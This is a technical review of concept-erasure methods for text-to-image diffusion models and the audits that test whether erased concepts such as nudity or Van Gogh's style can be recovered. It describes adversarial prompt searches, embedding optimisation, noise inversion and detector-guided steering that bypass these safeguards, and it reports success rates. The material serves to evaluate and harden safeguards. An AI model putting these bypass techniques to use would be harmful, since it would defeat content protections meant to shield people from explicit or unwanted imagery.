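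Avoidance and complete destruction can look equally successful with plain prompts. When an auditor bypasses the concept's name, the concept should return after avoidance but not after complete destruction, whichever route the auditor takes. Lu and colleagues infer the type of edit from how often the concept returns. They do not measure $p(x)$ directly or compare the results with a held-out model.

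### Gradient ascent and task vectors

The audit covers seven erasure methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u redirect the model's predictions. RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's against embeddings that still evoke the concept, and STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them. The last two, gradient ascent and task vectors, are intended to make the concept itself less likely. The researchers used each method to erase ten objects, such as churches, French horns and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

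Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy picture of the concept, $c$ is its caption and $\lambda$ is the step size. Because of the plus sign, each step makes the noise estimate worse. Unlike ESD, gradient ascent trains on clear examples of the concept throughout, so it degrades the network's predictions at states where a church has half formed. The loss has no upper limit, and long training ruins the whole model. Lu and colleagues therefore stopped after 60 steps, or after 10 for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks.

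The task-vector method begins by making the model better at the concept. One fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the concept, which changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0)$$

The difference in brackets is the task vector. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.40 to 0.42, subtracting the task vector at the strength Lu and colleagues chose, $\alpha = 1.75$, lowers the original weight to 0.365. When fine-tuning is a single small step of plain gradient descent, this subtraction is the same as gradient ascent, because it moves the weights up the slope of the loss. Over many steps the two methods differ, because gradient ascent recomputes the slope as the model changes, while subtracting the task vector moves the weights backwards along one straight line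 from their original values.

### How often the concept came back

Two of the probes optimise the model's text input. Textual inversion tests whether any embedding still produces the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk, an adversarial prompt search, looks for a prompt that does. The others keep the original prompt or supply a picture. Completion tests whether the edited model will finish an image of the concept that the unedited model started. The noise probe tests whether extra randomness during sampling brings the concept back, and inpainting tests whether the model can fill in a missing part of a picture of the concept.

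The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the erased concept. According to the paper's appendix, these averages cover the ten objects but not the styles.

| Method | Plain prompt | Optimised embedding | Adversarial prompt | Completion after 5 of 50 steps | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Added noise | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 69.1 |
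| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 69.1 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 68.2 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 68.5 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 63.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 66.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 61.7 |
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | – | 77.7 |

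UCE and ESD-x closely fit the description of avoidance. Both almost eliminate the concept on plain prompts, but the concept returned in about two-thirds of images or more once the researchers optimised an embedding. Lu and colleagues report standard deviations under four points for these rates, so chance doesn't explain the gap between UCE's 71.2% and gradient ascent's 0.6%. ESD-u's rate was less than half of ESD-x's, perhaps because ESD-u edits the self-attention layers.

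Erased concepts also returned without optimisation. When the unedited model ran the first ten steps, UCE went on to complete the concept in 62.1% of images. In one comparison, an ordinary stochastic sampler brought the concept back in 13% to 20% of images from UCE and the two ESD versions. In *EMMA*, an indirect description of a loyal, playful companion with a wagging tail was enough to bring the concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that light fine-tuning also restores erased concepts, although fine-tuning can teach a model the concept from scratch.

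The completion results also relate to a gap in ESD's training, since its loss seldom covers half-formed images of the erased concept. When the researchers gave the edited models such images, ESD-x completed most of those taken from the tenth step. The model edited with gradient ascent, which trains on noisy pictures of the concept, completed 3.2% of them.

### Methods change rank between probes

Under the adversarial prompt search, the recovery rate was 7.2% for RECE and 6.5% for gradient ascent, so an auditor who ran only that test would rate the two methods as similar. With an optimised embedding, RECE's recovery rate was 58.2%, close to that of the methods it was meant to improve on.

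STEREO had the lowest rate of the concept returning under both adversarial prompts and added noise. Its rate on completion was also low when the unedited model had drawn the first five steps, but rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when it had drawn ten, probably because STEREO trains against unusual ways of asking for the concept and not against partly drawn images. The task-vector edit had nearly three times STEREO's rate under adversarial prompts, but less than a third of STEREO's rate on completion after ten steps. ESD-u had a lower rate than UCE on every probe except added noise, where the concept returned in 27.7% of ESD-u's images and 21.9% of UCE's.

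The NeurIPS version adds a probe in which a separate classifier, trained to recognise the concept in unfinished latents, steers the sampling trajectory towards it. An online summary of the final paper by Lu and colleagues gives recovery rates of 45.6% for UCE, 30.2% for the task-vector edit, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. On this evidence, the task-vector edit left much more of the concept behind than its 6.2% with optimised embeddings suggested. Combining the classifier with added noise raised STEREO's rate to 20.3% and gradient ascent's only to 4.1%. However, unlike the plain noise probe, the classifier steers the sampling with outside information about what the concept looks like.

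The probes in the table also differ in their search budgets. For the noise probe, the researchers generated several images per prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept, so the table is better for comparing methods under one probe than for ranking the probes. Comparisons between papers are even harder. The software library *eval-unlearn* (2026) runs twelve erasure methods through nine metrics under one protocol because inconsistent testing had hidden trade-offs between erasure and image quality.

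Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Their figures support this for four of the seven methods: UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD. STEREO and task vectors behave like destruction on some probes and like avoidance on others. Gradient ascent stayed below 7% on every probe except inpainting. However, gradient ascent and STEREO also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, and a generally damaged model may fail to draw a church because of that damage rather than because the concept was erased.

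### Why every method scores above 60% on inpainting

The inpainting scores are poor evidence that the methods failed to erase concepts, because the classifier judged the whole picture and the hole covered only about a fifth of it. A classifier could still recognize a church in a photograph if the model filled the hole with a grey smudge. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%, against 77.7% for the unedited model.

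Lu and colleagues do not report how the classifier scores the same pictures with the hole left blank, which would show how much of the 61.7% comes from the visible surroundings. Their CLIP scores are more informative because they cover only the filled area. The score was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. All seven methods lowered it, but many of the differences between methods are small relative to the standard deviations of two to three points.

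In one striking example, the task-vector model was given most of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and filled in the rest recognisably, even though optimised embeddings seldom recovered erased concepts from such models. The model may have retained some information about the painting, or it may have extended the surrounding brushwork, which a model could do without having learned Van Gogh's style.

### Tracing the outputs as erasure proceeds

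Images generated partway through the edit provide a different kind of evidence. Lu and colleagues edited models at increasing strengths, generated 25 images per concept at each strength, and measured how far the images' average CLIP embedding had moved from that of the original images.

With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the images degraded gradually and tended to settle on one substitute. With ESD, much of the increase came early before the distance levelled off, and the substitutes varied widely. Both patterns match the theory. If guidance still steers towards churches but churches have become improbable, the model should keep producing the same nearby concept. If the edit has disabled the guidance, the prompt should produce the same mix of images as no prompt.

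However, a consistent substitute does not prove that the concept was destroyed. Ablating Concepts redirects "Grumpy Cat" to ordinary cats, so it would produce consistent substitutes by design while leaving the original concept largely in place. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can produce consistent substitutes. The shape of the curves is also hard to compare, because the methods have no common unit of strength. For task vectors, strength is the multiplier $\alpha$, which has no direct counterpart in ESD. Tracing helps to separate ESD from gradient ascent, but it would not reliably classify a new method.

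### Estimating the concept's probability

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tries to measure how probable the concept still is. Suppose one may nudge the sampler at every step, and let $u_t$ be the nudge at time $t$. If $E$ is the set of images that show the concept, a result from control theory gives

$$-\log P(x_0\in E) \;=\; \min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac12\int \lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt\right]$$

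where the minimum runs over nudges that always lead to $E$. Zhu calls this quantity the barrier. The more probable the concept, the less pushing it takes. If the model draws it once in a thousand images, the barrier is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$.

The exact minimum cannot be computed for a real network, so Zhu estimates it with a limited search and counts a success only when two image models both recognise the concept. As a check, Zhu also generated 1,500 ordinary images with each edited model and used separate detectors to count how many showed the concept. In all 18 comparisons between two methods for the same concept, the method with the higher barrier produced the concept less often. The table below shows the results for nudity, with the last column calculated directly from the observed share.

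| Method | Estimated barrier | Share of images with nudity | Barrier implied by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The barrier estimates are in the right order, but their magnitudes are far off. A barrier of 224.5 would mean that nudity practically never appears, yet RECE produced it in about one image in seventy. Zhu therefore claims only that the ranking is meaningful, and notes that a high estimate may just mean the search missed an easier path.

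A high barrier also does not necessarily mean deep removal. Zhu computes it with the model given the concept's own prompt, so it reflects how rarely the model draws the concept when asked, which redirection alone can change. Lu and colleagues define destruction in terms of the concept's probability without a prompt. Zhu's audit uses the cross-attention version of ESD, ESD-x, which has the highest average barrier of the three methods in the main comparison. In Lu and colleagues' audit, an optimised embedding brought concepts back in 65.9% of images from ESD-x. Zhu did find that some models with a high barrier were vulnerable to text attacks, and recommends using both kinds of test.

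In the same audit, the results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampler away from unsafe content without changing the model's weights, produced nudity in 14.1% of images from a standard set of mostly indirect prompts. On explicit prompts the rate was 85.5%, only slightly below the unedited model's 88.2%.

### Flux and video models

Lu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Zhu's method does not yet extend to rectified-flow models. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing methods on the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and on Flux 1.0. The audit adds noise to a picture of the erased concept, has the edited model restore the picture with a blank prompt, and records a classifier's confidence that the result shows the concept. Because the prompt is blank, an edit that only redirects the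 concept's name is unlikely to affect the result.

On Flux, where each method had to erase ten objects at once, that confidence ranged from 0.63 to 0.76. But the methods had barely erased the objects. On plain prompts, a classifier still found them in 76% to 86% of images, compared with 89% for the unedited model. The Flux results show that these methods transfer badly to a newer architecture, at least with ten concepts at once, but they are little evidence of what a successful erasure would leave behind.

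Nudity on SDXL is a better test. STEREO and AdvUnlearn, both designed to withstand adversarial prompts, cut the number of body parts a nudity detector found on ordinary prompts by 62% and 66%. Three kinds of prompt search still succeeded in 65% to 79% of attempts, and the classifier's confidence in the blank-prompt audit was 0.65 and 0.72. Deng and colleagues read such scores as proof that the concept remains in the network, but the noisy picture already contains part of the concept, and they report no score for the unedited model or a held-out one. They also use the audit to promote their own erasure method, which scored 0.21.

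A second measure in the paper is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues define it as the similarity between the restored image and the original picture of the concept, but they treat a higher value as better erasure, so a model that restored the concept perfectly would get the best score.

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) audited erasure in newer video models (two versions of CogVideoX and one of Wan2.2), all transformers that predict velocities. After every erasure method tested, an embedding optimised with the weights frozen could still make the models produce the concept to some extent. Negative prompts, which work only on the input, were the easiest to overcome, while edits to the weights held up better.

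Xie and colleagues found that some erased concepts were absent from a video's early frames but gradually emerged in later ones, so averaging a detector's score over all frames can hide a failure. An embedding optimised against one erasure method often worked against others on the same family of models, as one would expect if the edits had left much of the same underlying ability in place.

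## What a recovered image proves

Most audits treat a concept's return as a sign that the model never lost it. In October 2025, Gao, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Revoking Amnesia* that erasure methods in general bias the sampling trajectory away from a concept without deleting it, so the erasure is reversible. They reasoned that if changing the weights works by steering the trajectory, then steering it during sampling should undo the change. With the weights fixed, their search for such steering raised the nudity detection rate to 92–100% in five erased versions of Flux, though the same search also raised it from 44% to 100% in the unerased model.

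Gao and colleagues also measured how far erasure turns the predicted velocity. Redirection would produce both findings, but they support the claim only if removing the concept would not produce them too. Gao and colleagues did not test a model that had never learned the concept.

### Any successful erasure deflects the velocity

Gao and colleagues ran the original Flux and three erased versions with the same prompts and random seeds. They compared the predicted velocities by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

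| Sampling step | Ablating Concepts | ESD | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 27 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

They interpret these numbers as showing that erasure steers the trajectory around the concept. But a deterministic sampler computes the image only from the starting noise and the predicted velocities, so if two networks turn the same noise into different pictures, their velocities must differ at some step. Retraining from scratch without the concept would therefore change the velocities too.

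A toy case shows how large that deflection can be. Suppose an image is a single number, +1 for a church and −1 for a house, and the prompt "old building" produces each equally often. The velocity target is $\epsilon - x_0$. At pure noise, the input contains no information about which image it came from, so the network's best prediction is $\epsilon$ minus the average image. For the original network the average is 0, and at $\epsilon = -0.5$ it predicts −0.5. For a held-out network trained only on houses the average is −1, and it predicts +0.5. The two velocities point in opposite directions, even though the held-out network never learned about churches and so cannot be steering away from them.

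The size of the deflection is not a good guide to the strength of erasure either. Gao and colleagues attribute EraseAnything's strong erasure to its large deflection, but on their own nudity prompts it left nudity in 29% of images, compared with 21% and 15% for two versions of ESD. The figures for the last steps are also ambiguous. If each model followed its own trajectory from the shared noise, the networks were processing different images by step 27, and even a single network predicts different velocities for different images.

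Comparing velocities at a state where the concept has half formed would be more informative. A redirected network should still predict roughly what the original does there, and a held-out network should not. The completion test in Lu and colleagues' audit comes close to this comparison, which makes it better evidence of redirection than the angles in the table.

### What a search adds to any model

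The recovery rates have a similar problem. In the unerased Flux, where there was nothing to recover, the search raised the rate by 56 percentage points. Some of the rise in the erased models must therefore come from the search making any version of Flux draw more nudity. One of the five erased models, edited with EAP, started at 44%, the same as the unerased model. Judged by plain prompts, it had not lost the concept at all, so its rise to 100% only repeats the control result.

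Other searches have the same effect. *BARRIER* (2026), a paper on a different erasure method, tried three of them on the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4, and nudity detection rose from 75% to 90–95%.

Even a search that optimises nothing can raise the rate, simply by making several attempts and counting any success. If a concept appears in a share $p$ of a model's images, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent images is

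$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a concept appears in 2% of images, the chance that at least one of 50 independently sampled images shows it is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. A paper that counted only the best image from each batch of 50 would report a rate of about 64% instead of 2%, even though the model is the same.

Gao and colleagues' search also gets more than one try at each prompt. If every prompt were equally likely to produce nudity, ten ordinary images per prompt would find it for 99.7% of prompts in the unerased Flux. In the most strongly edited version, which showed nudity in 15% of images, twenty would find it for 96%. The true figures would be lower because real prompts differ, and some may never produce nudity. The paper doesn't report a figure for plain repeated sampling, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from steering.

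Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, scored a noise-based probe on a single image per attempt, which removed the advantage of selection. The probe succeeded 4% of the time on average across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. Lu and colleagues, who kept the best of several images, had reported success rates of 13% to 31% for UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The two studies erased different concepts, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

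However, selection can multiply a small probability by at most the number of images, so a concept that appears once in a million images would turn up in only 0.005% of batches of 50. A search that raises a concept's probability from almost zero to near certainty must also use either an ability the model still has or information the search adds.

### Detectors and target pictures bring in information

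Gao and colleagues' search used scores from a nudity detector and two general-purpose vision-language models, which can judge how well an image matches a description. These evaluators can recognize the concept even if it has been erased from the image model. Gao and colleagues also used the nudity detector to count successes, so some of those successes may be images that only the detector would classify as nudity.

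Shi and colleagues ran into this problem with their own audit, which adds a signal taken from the original model's internal activations to the erased model. In one test on a model with Van Gogh's style erased, the average style score rose to 0.72, compared with 0.92 for the original model, but the pictures were almost uniform fields of orange. The classifier had to choose among five styles, and Van Gogh was the closest match. Other outputs showed cat fur but no cat. Three human judges found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in ten of 20 images from a model with "cat" erased, and in one of 20 images from a random control.

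Target pictures supply far more information than a score does. The optimised-embedding results in Lu and colleagues' audit rely on textual inversion, which *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced so that users could teach a frozen model a new "word" for a concept of their own, typically from three to five pictures. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes such techniques as a way to inject concepts from reference images. If an embedding can convey what a user's own toy looks like to a model that has never seen it, it can also convey part of an erased concept.

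The embedding results still have some value. Lu and colleagues' optimised embeddings almost never brought a concept back after gradient ascent, so in some models, pictures alone are not enough to recover it. But gradient ascent also damages the model more generally, and we don't know how a held-out model without that damage would score.

A search over the starting noise has even more freedom. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that searching the noise while leaving the prompt unchanged succeeded in more than half of attempts against each of eight existing erasure methods. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished latent, so in principle the "noise" can contain the entire picture.

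### Starting noises that redraw a given picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues tested models from nine erasure methods on six concepts. For each picture of an erased concept, they looked for a starting noise from which the erased model would redraw it, a task called inversion. They hypothesized that a properly erased model should have no *likely* starting noise that leads to a good picture of the concept. Every method failed this test, because the models reproduced the pictures closely from starting noises that seemed about as likely as those of ordinary photographs.

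"Likely" has a precise meaning here. The sampler draws its starting noise $z$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, so the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

with $D = 16{,}384$. The only property of $z$ in this formula is its length. Random draws give an average of about 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far the values for the erased concept lie from those of random draws, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs:

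$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(\text{erased concept},\ \text{random draws})}{\text{EMD}(\text{ordinary photographs},\ \text{random draws})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average amount that values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. A large $d$ would mean that erasure had made the concept hard to recover while leaving other pictures unaffected. The largest $d$ was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many erased models scored about the same as the unerased one, and some scored below 1.

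The test shows that erasure hardly changed how these models encode pictures of the concept, but not that a user would come across such a starting noise. In the example the paper plots, a model with nudity erased, the averages for the erased concept and for ordinary photographs were 24,400 and 24,900. Both are more than ten standard deviations above the average for random draws, so in practice nobody would draw either kind of noise by chance.

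Rusanovsky and colleagues also found many distinct starting noises that produce the same picture, and suggest that this may make complete erasure intractable. I think there is a simpler explanation.

Erasure doesn't change the decoder, which maps many different latents to nearly the same picture. A deterministic sampler connects each of those latents to its own starting noise. The variety of starting noises would then come from the decoder and reveal little about the erased concept.

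One experiment in the paper hints at how well inversion can reproduce unfamiliar images. The researchers cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and had a model trained without churches redraw the result. After they put the patches back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, but a classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The redrawn picture was also a poor copy. So inversion can preserve much, but not all, of a picture even when the model never learned anything like it. The model might do better with an intact church, since a shuffled one is much stranger.

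### Recovery from an untrained network

In August 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct control in *TINA+*. They applied inversion to an untrained network with random weights. With a blank prompt and 50 target pictures per concept, the network "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48% to 60% of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 86% to 88%. The higher figure in each pair came from the optimised inversion method the same group had presented earlier that year.

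To see how this can happen, take a network that always predicts zero noise. The deterministic sampling step then reduces to

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;x_t$$

and every step just multiplies the state by a number slightly above 1. If the starting "noise" is a faint copy of a photograph, the sampler brightens it until the photograph is back. All the information about the face was in the starting point.

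A faint copy gives itself away by its length. When genuine noise mixes with a latent $x_0$, the expected squared length at step $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_t\rVert^2 = \alpha_t\lVert x_0\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha_t)\,D$$

which rises towards 16,384 as noise replaces the picture. In the untrained network, Xiang and colleagues saw the squared length move the other way. They therefore added a consistency constraint that penalises trajectories whose squared length falls far below the expected value. With the constraint, the untrained network's recovery rate dropped to 0% for both concepts.

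Recovery from erased models stayed high under the same constraint, averaging 92% for nudity and 67% for Van Gogh's style, each across eight erasure methods, and between 75% and 90% for four kinds of object. This rules out the faint-copy explanation for most of these recoveries and is the best evidence so far that inversion draws on something the erased models have learned.

A trained model may not need to have learned the erased concept to reproduce an image of it. A model trained on everything except churches can draw walls, windows, towers and sky, which an untrained network cannot, and it might be able to redraw a given church from those parts. The constraint would not necessarily prevent this, because it limits only the overall length of the state, and a state of normal length can still encode a picture.

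The results leave both readings open. Nudity returned in 97% of cases after both UCE, one of the easiest edits to bypass with text, and STEREO, one of the hardest. For churches, seven of the eight methods scored between 90% and 94%. Perhaps none of these edits affects the model's visual knowledge, as Xiang and colleagues conclude. But the test may mostly measure how well a trained model can copy a picture, which would also give similar scores for very different edits.

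The paper also offers evidence from activations inside the edited networks. The recovered starting noises for four objects looked alike, but their activations formed a separate cluster for each object. However, each object had its own edited network, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the four networks. A held-out network might also respond differently to a parachute and a fish, since the pictures have different shapes and colours.

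### Does sampling noise bring back every concept?

An appendix to the preprint of Lu and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect recovery without any target picture. It models sampling with added noise as

$$dx = f_\theta(x,t)\,dt + \eta\,dW_t$$

where $f_\theta$ is the direction computed from the edited network, $W_t$ is Brownian motion (a continuous random jitter) and $\eta$ is its strength. A theorem by Stroock and Varadhan describes which paths such a process can follow. According to Lu and colleagues, it implies that the jitter has a positive probability of carrying the state into the region of half-formed pictures of the concept. From there the network may finish the picture, so the probability of a final image with the concept is positive too.

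The theorem supports only the step into that region, and this step works for any network because the jitter pushes in every direction regardless of what the network has learned. Finishing the picture depends on an assumption that the appendix calls partial latent retention, which is that the edited network's prediction still contains a weak signal of the concept in some of those states. But an audit needs to find out whether that signal remains. The assumption would be unnecessary if the jitter continued to the end, since random noise can in principle produce any picture, but the conclusion would then hold equally for a model that had never seen the concept.

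Knowing that an event has positive probability also isn't enough to infer how often it occurs. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 in $10^{24}$, so someone who drew one value per second would wait around four quadrillion years on average to see a value that large.

The rates Lu and colleagues measured with an ordinary stochastic sampler are much better evidence than the proof. No detector or target image guided that sampler, and random noise could hardly bring erased concepts back in more than one image in ten unless the network contributed.

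### Comparing with a model that never learned the concept

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes the core aim of machine unlearning as making a model behave as though it had never received certain training data. The held-out standard turns that aim into a test. Let $R(B)$ be the recovery rate at search budget $B$. Then the erased model passes if

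$$R_{\text{erased}}(B) - R_{\text{held-out}}(B) \le \delta$$

for a small margin $\delta$ fixed in advance. Both models must face the same search, with the same detectors and target pictures. Whatever the search brings in from outside then helps both models, and the difference between them reflects what the erased model has kept.

The comparison must also include the unerased model, to show that the test can detect the concept when it is present. If the unerased and held-out models score about the same, the budget is either too small to recover anything or so large that it recovers everything, and the erased model's score can't show whether the concept remains. Inversion without the consistency constraint may well recover everything. Results at several budgets would show where the models begin to differ.

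The studies with comparable recovery rates each ran part of this comparison:

| Study | Unerased model | Erased models | Model without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, nudity | 100% | 92–100% | None |
| Xiang and colleagues, Van Gogh's style | – | 46–74% | Untrained network, 0% |
| Shi and colleagues, 13 concepts | 89% (plain prompts) | 40% on average | None |

Gao and colleagues' results would show almost no sign of retained knowledge in their erased models if a version of Flux trained without the concept reached 90% under the same search, but would be strong evidence against the erasure if it reached 5%. Neither outcome would be surprising, so the lack of this comparison matters a lot. Training a held-out model of that size is expensive, but a smaller one would be enough to test the searches. One could also give an unedited model pictures of something that did not exist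 when its training data was collected, and measure how often a search "recovers" it.

Shi and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the concept's signal from the effect of disturbing the network. Adding a signal for the wrong concept gave a recovery rate of 4%, and a random signal of the same strength gave 2%, so disturbance alone does not explain the 40% rate for the correct concept. But the signal came from the original model, and they acknowledge that the erased model may have built the concept from information in the signal. They also found that the signal could evoke the concept even when the prompt left it out.

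Their study also shows that the researchers' own choices count as part of the search budget. In an exploratory comparison, they reported a 76% recovery rate for cats after UCE, but they had selected the better of two versions of the audit on the same test images. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new images, it succeeded in 7 of 48 cases (15%), compared with none for the random control.

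Small samples are another obstacle. With 50 attempts per model and recovery rates near 10%, the difference between two models has a standard error of six percentage points, so an erased model could exceed the held-out one by ten points and still appear to pass. Supporting a margin of five points would take about 200 attempts per model, even if the two observed rates were equal. A badly damaged model would also pass, so the criterion has to be paired with a test of utility.

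A recovered image can matter even when it doesn't show whether the model retained the erased concept. If a detector-guided search produces new explicit images, the safeguard has failed, whether the concept came from the model or from the search. Inversion does less practical harm because the user must already have the image that the model reconstructs.

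## Training erasure against many prompts and starting noises

A search for inputs that bring an erased concept back can also help to erase it. The developer runs the search during training, erases the concept at whatever input the search finds, and then searches again. The idea comes from adversarial training of image classifiers, in which the classifier learns from inputs altered to fool it. *Receler* (2023), an early version for diffusion models, alternated between erasing a concept and learning adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn, RECE and STEREO also search over text or its embeddings. A method from September 2026 extends the training to the random starting noise.

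### An objective with two levels

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the problem as one optimisation nested inside another. With the notation used for ESD, it is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{*}(x_t,r,t)\rVert^2$$

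$$\text{where}\quad c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{*}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

The second line is the inner search. Here $c$ is a prompt that names the concept, $c'$ is an altered version that must stay close to it, and $\epsilon_{*}$ is the frozen original network. The search looks for the $c'$ that makes the edited network's prediction match the original's prediction for $c$. If they match, the edited model generates the concept again.

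The first line is the outer update, which changes the weights $\theta$. Its first term is the ESD loss with $c_{\text{adv}}$ in place of the concept's name, so it steers the prediction for the newly found prompt away from the concept. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any change in the model's predictions for ordinary prompts $r$ from a retention set.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the original network predicts (1, 2) for "church" and ESD changes this to (1, −2). Suppose an altered prompt also gave (1, 2) in the original network and still gives (1, 1.9) after the edit. The inner search picks that prompt because its prediction has hardly moved, and the outer update then pushes that prediction towards (1, −2). Each update can create a new way to generate the concept, so the search has to run again at every training step.

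### AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues first applied this scheme to the U-Net, the network that ESD edits. The table shows their results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The recovery rate is the rate under UnlearnDiffAtk, an adversarial prompt search that differs from the one used in training.

| Part trained | Adversarial search | Retention loss | Recovery rate | FID |
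|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| U-Net (plain ESD) | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder (AdvUnlearn) | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adversarial search on the U-Net lowered the recovery rate by 30 percentage points but made the images much worse. The retention loss repaired most of the damage but raised the recovery rate by 21 points. The final method therefore trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which lowered the rate to 21.13% with an FID close to that of plain ESD.

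Training the text encoder may matter more here than the adversarial search. Plain ESD applied to the text encoder, without the search, had a recovery rate of only 3.52%, but it badly degraded image quality. The comparison doesn't include a text encoder trained with the retention loss but without the search, so it cannot show how much the search contributes.

The retention set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object class. A language model screened out prompts related to the erased concept, and each training step uses five of the rest. The same recipe gave recovery rates of 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. The trained encoder also works in related models without further training, though less well in more distant ones. It cut the recovery rate for nudity from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in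 DreamShaper, a customised model.

The inner search makes training slow. With 30 search steps, each update took 78.57 seconds on one GPU, and all 1,000 updates took about 22 hours. Using a single search step cut this to 12.13 seconds per update, or about 3.4 hours in total, but raised the recovery rate for nudity to 28.87%. *R.A.C.E* (2024), another adversarial method, also uses a one-step search because existing searches take too much compute to run inside training.

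AdvUnlearn is weaker against optimised embeddings. Zhang and colleagues measured recovery rates of 39.44% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 24% to 48% across four kinds of object.

### RECE repeats a closed-form edit

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the slow inner search with a method called RECE. RECE first edits the cross-attention matrices with UCE. It then calculates which embedding produces nearly the same keys and values after the edit as the erased word did before it, erases that embedding with the same formula, and repeats. Both steps have exact solutions, so the whole edit takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE and 3,720 for ESD.

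Erasing the calculated embeddings without restriction badly damaged unrelated images, so Gong and colleagues penalized the embedding's length. Erasing a vector of zeros would change nothing, so erasing a short vector should change little. When erasing nudity, they stopped after three rounds because later embeddings no longer produced it.

In images generated from 4,703 mostly indirect prompts, a detector found 66 exposed body parts after RECE and 186 after UCE. Two prompt-search methods with access to the weights still succeeded in about 65% of attempts against RECE, compared with 80% against UCE.

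The results also show that the starting word limits what RECE erases. RECE removed 96% of the female body parts detected in the original model's images but only 82% of the male ones. For the prompt "nudity", the original model generates images of almost only women, and Gong and colleagues conclude that the embeddings derived from that word carry the same bias.

RECE has a more basic limit, which follows from its formula. Every edited matrix has the form

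$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}}\,M$$

where $M$ depends only on the embeddings of the erased, anchor and preserved concepts, and is the same in every layer. Text enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net only through these matrices. The edited model therefore treats an embedding $e$ exactly as the original model would treat $Me$.

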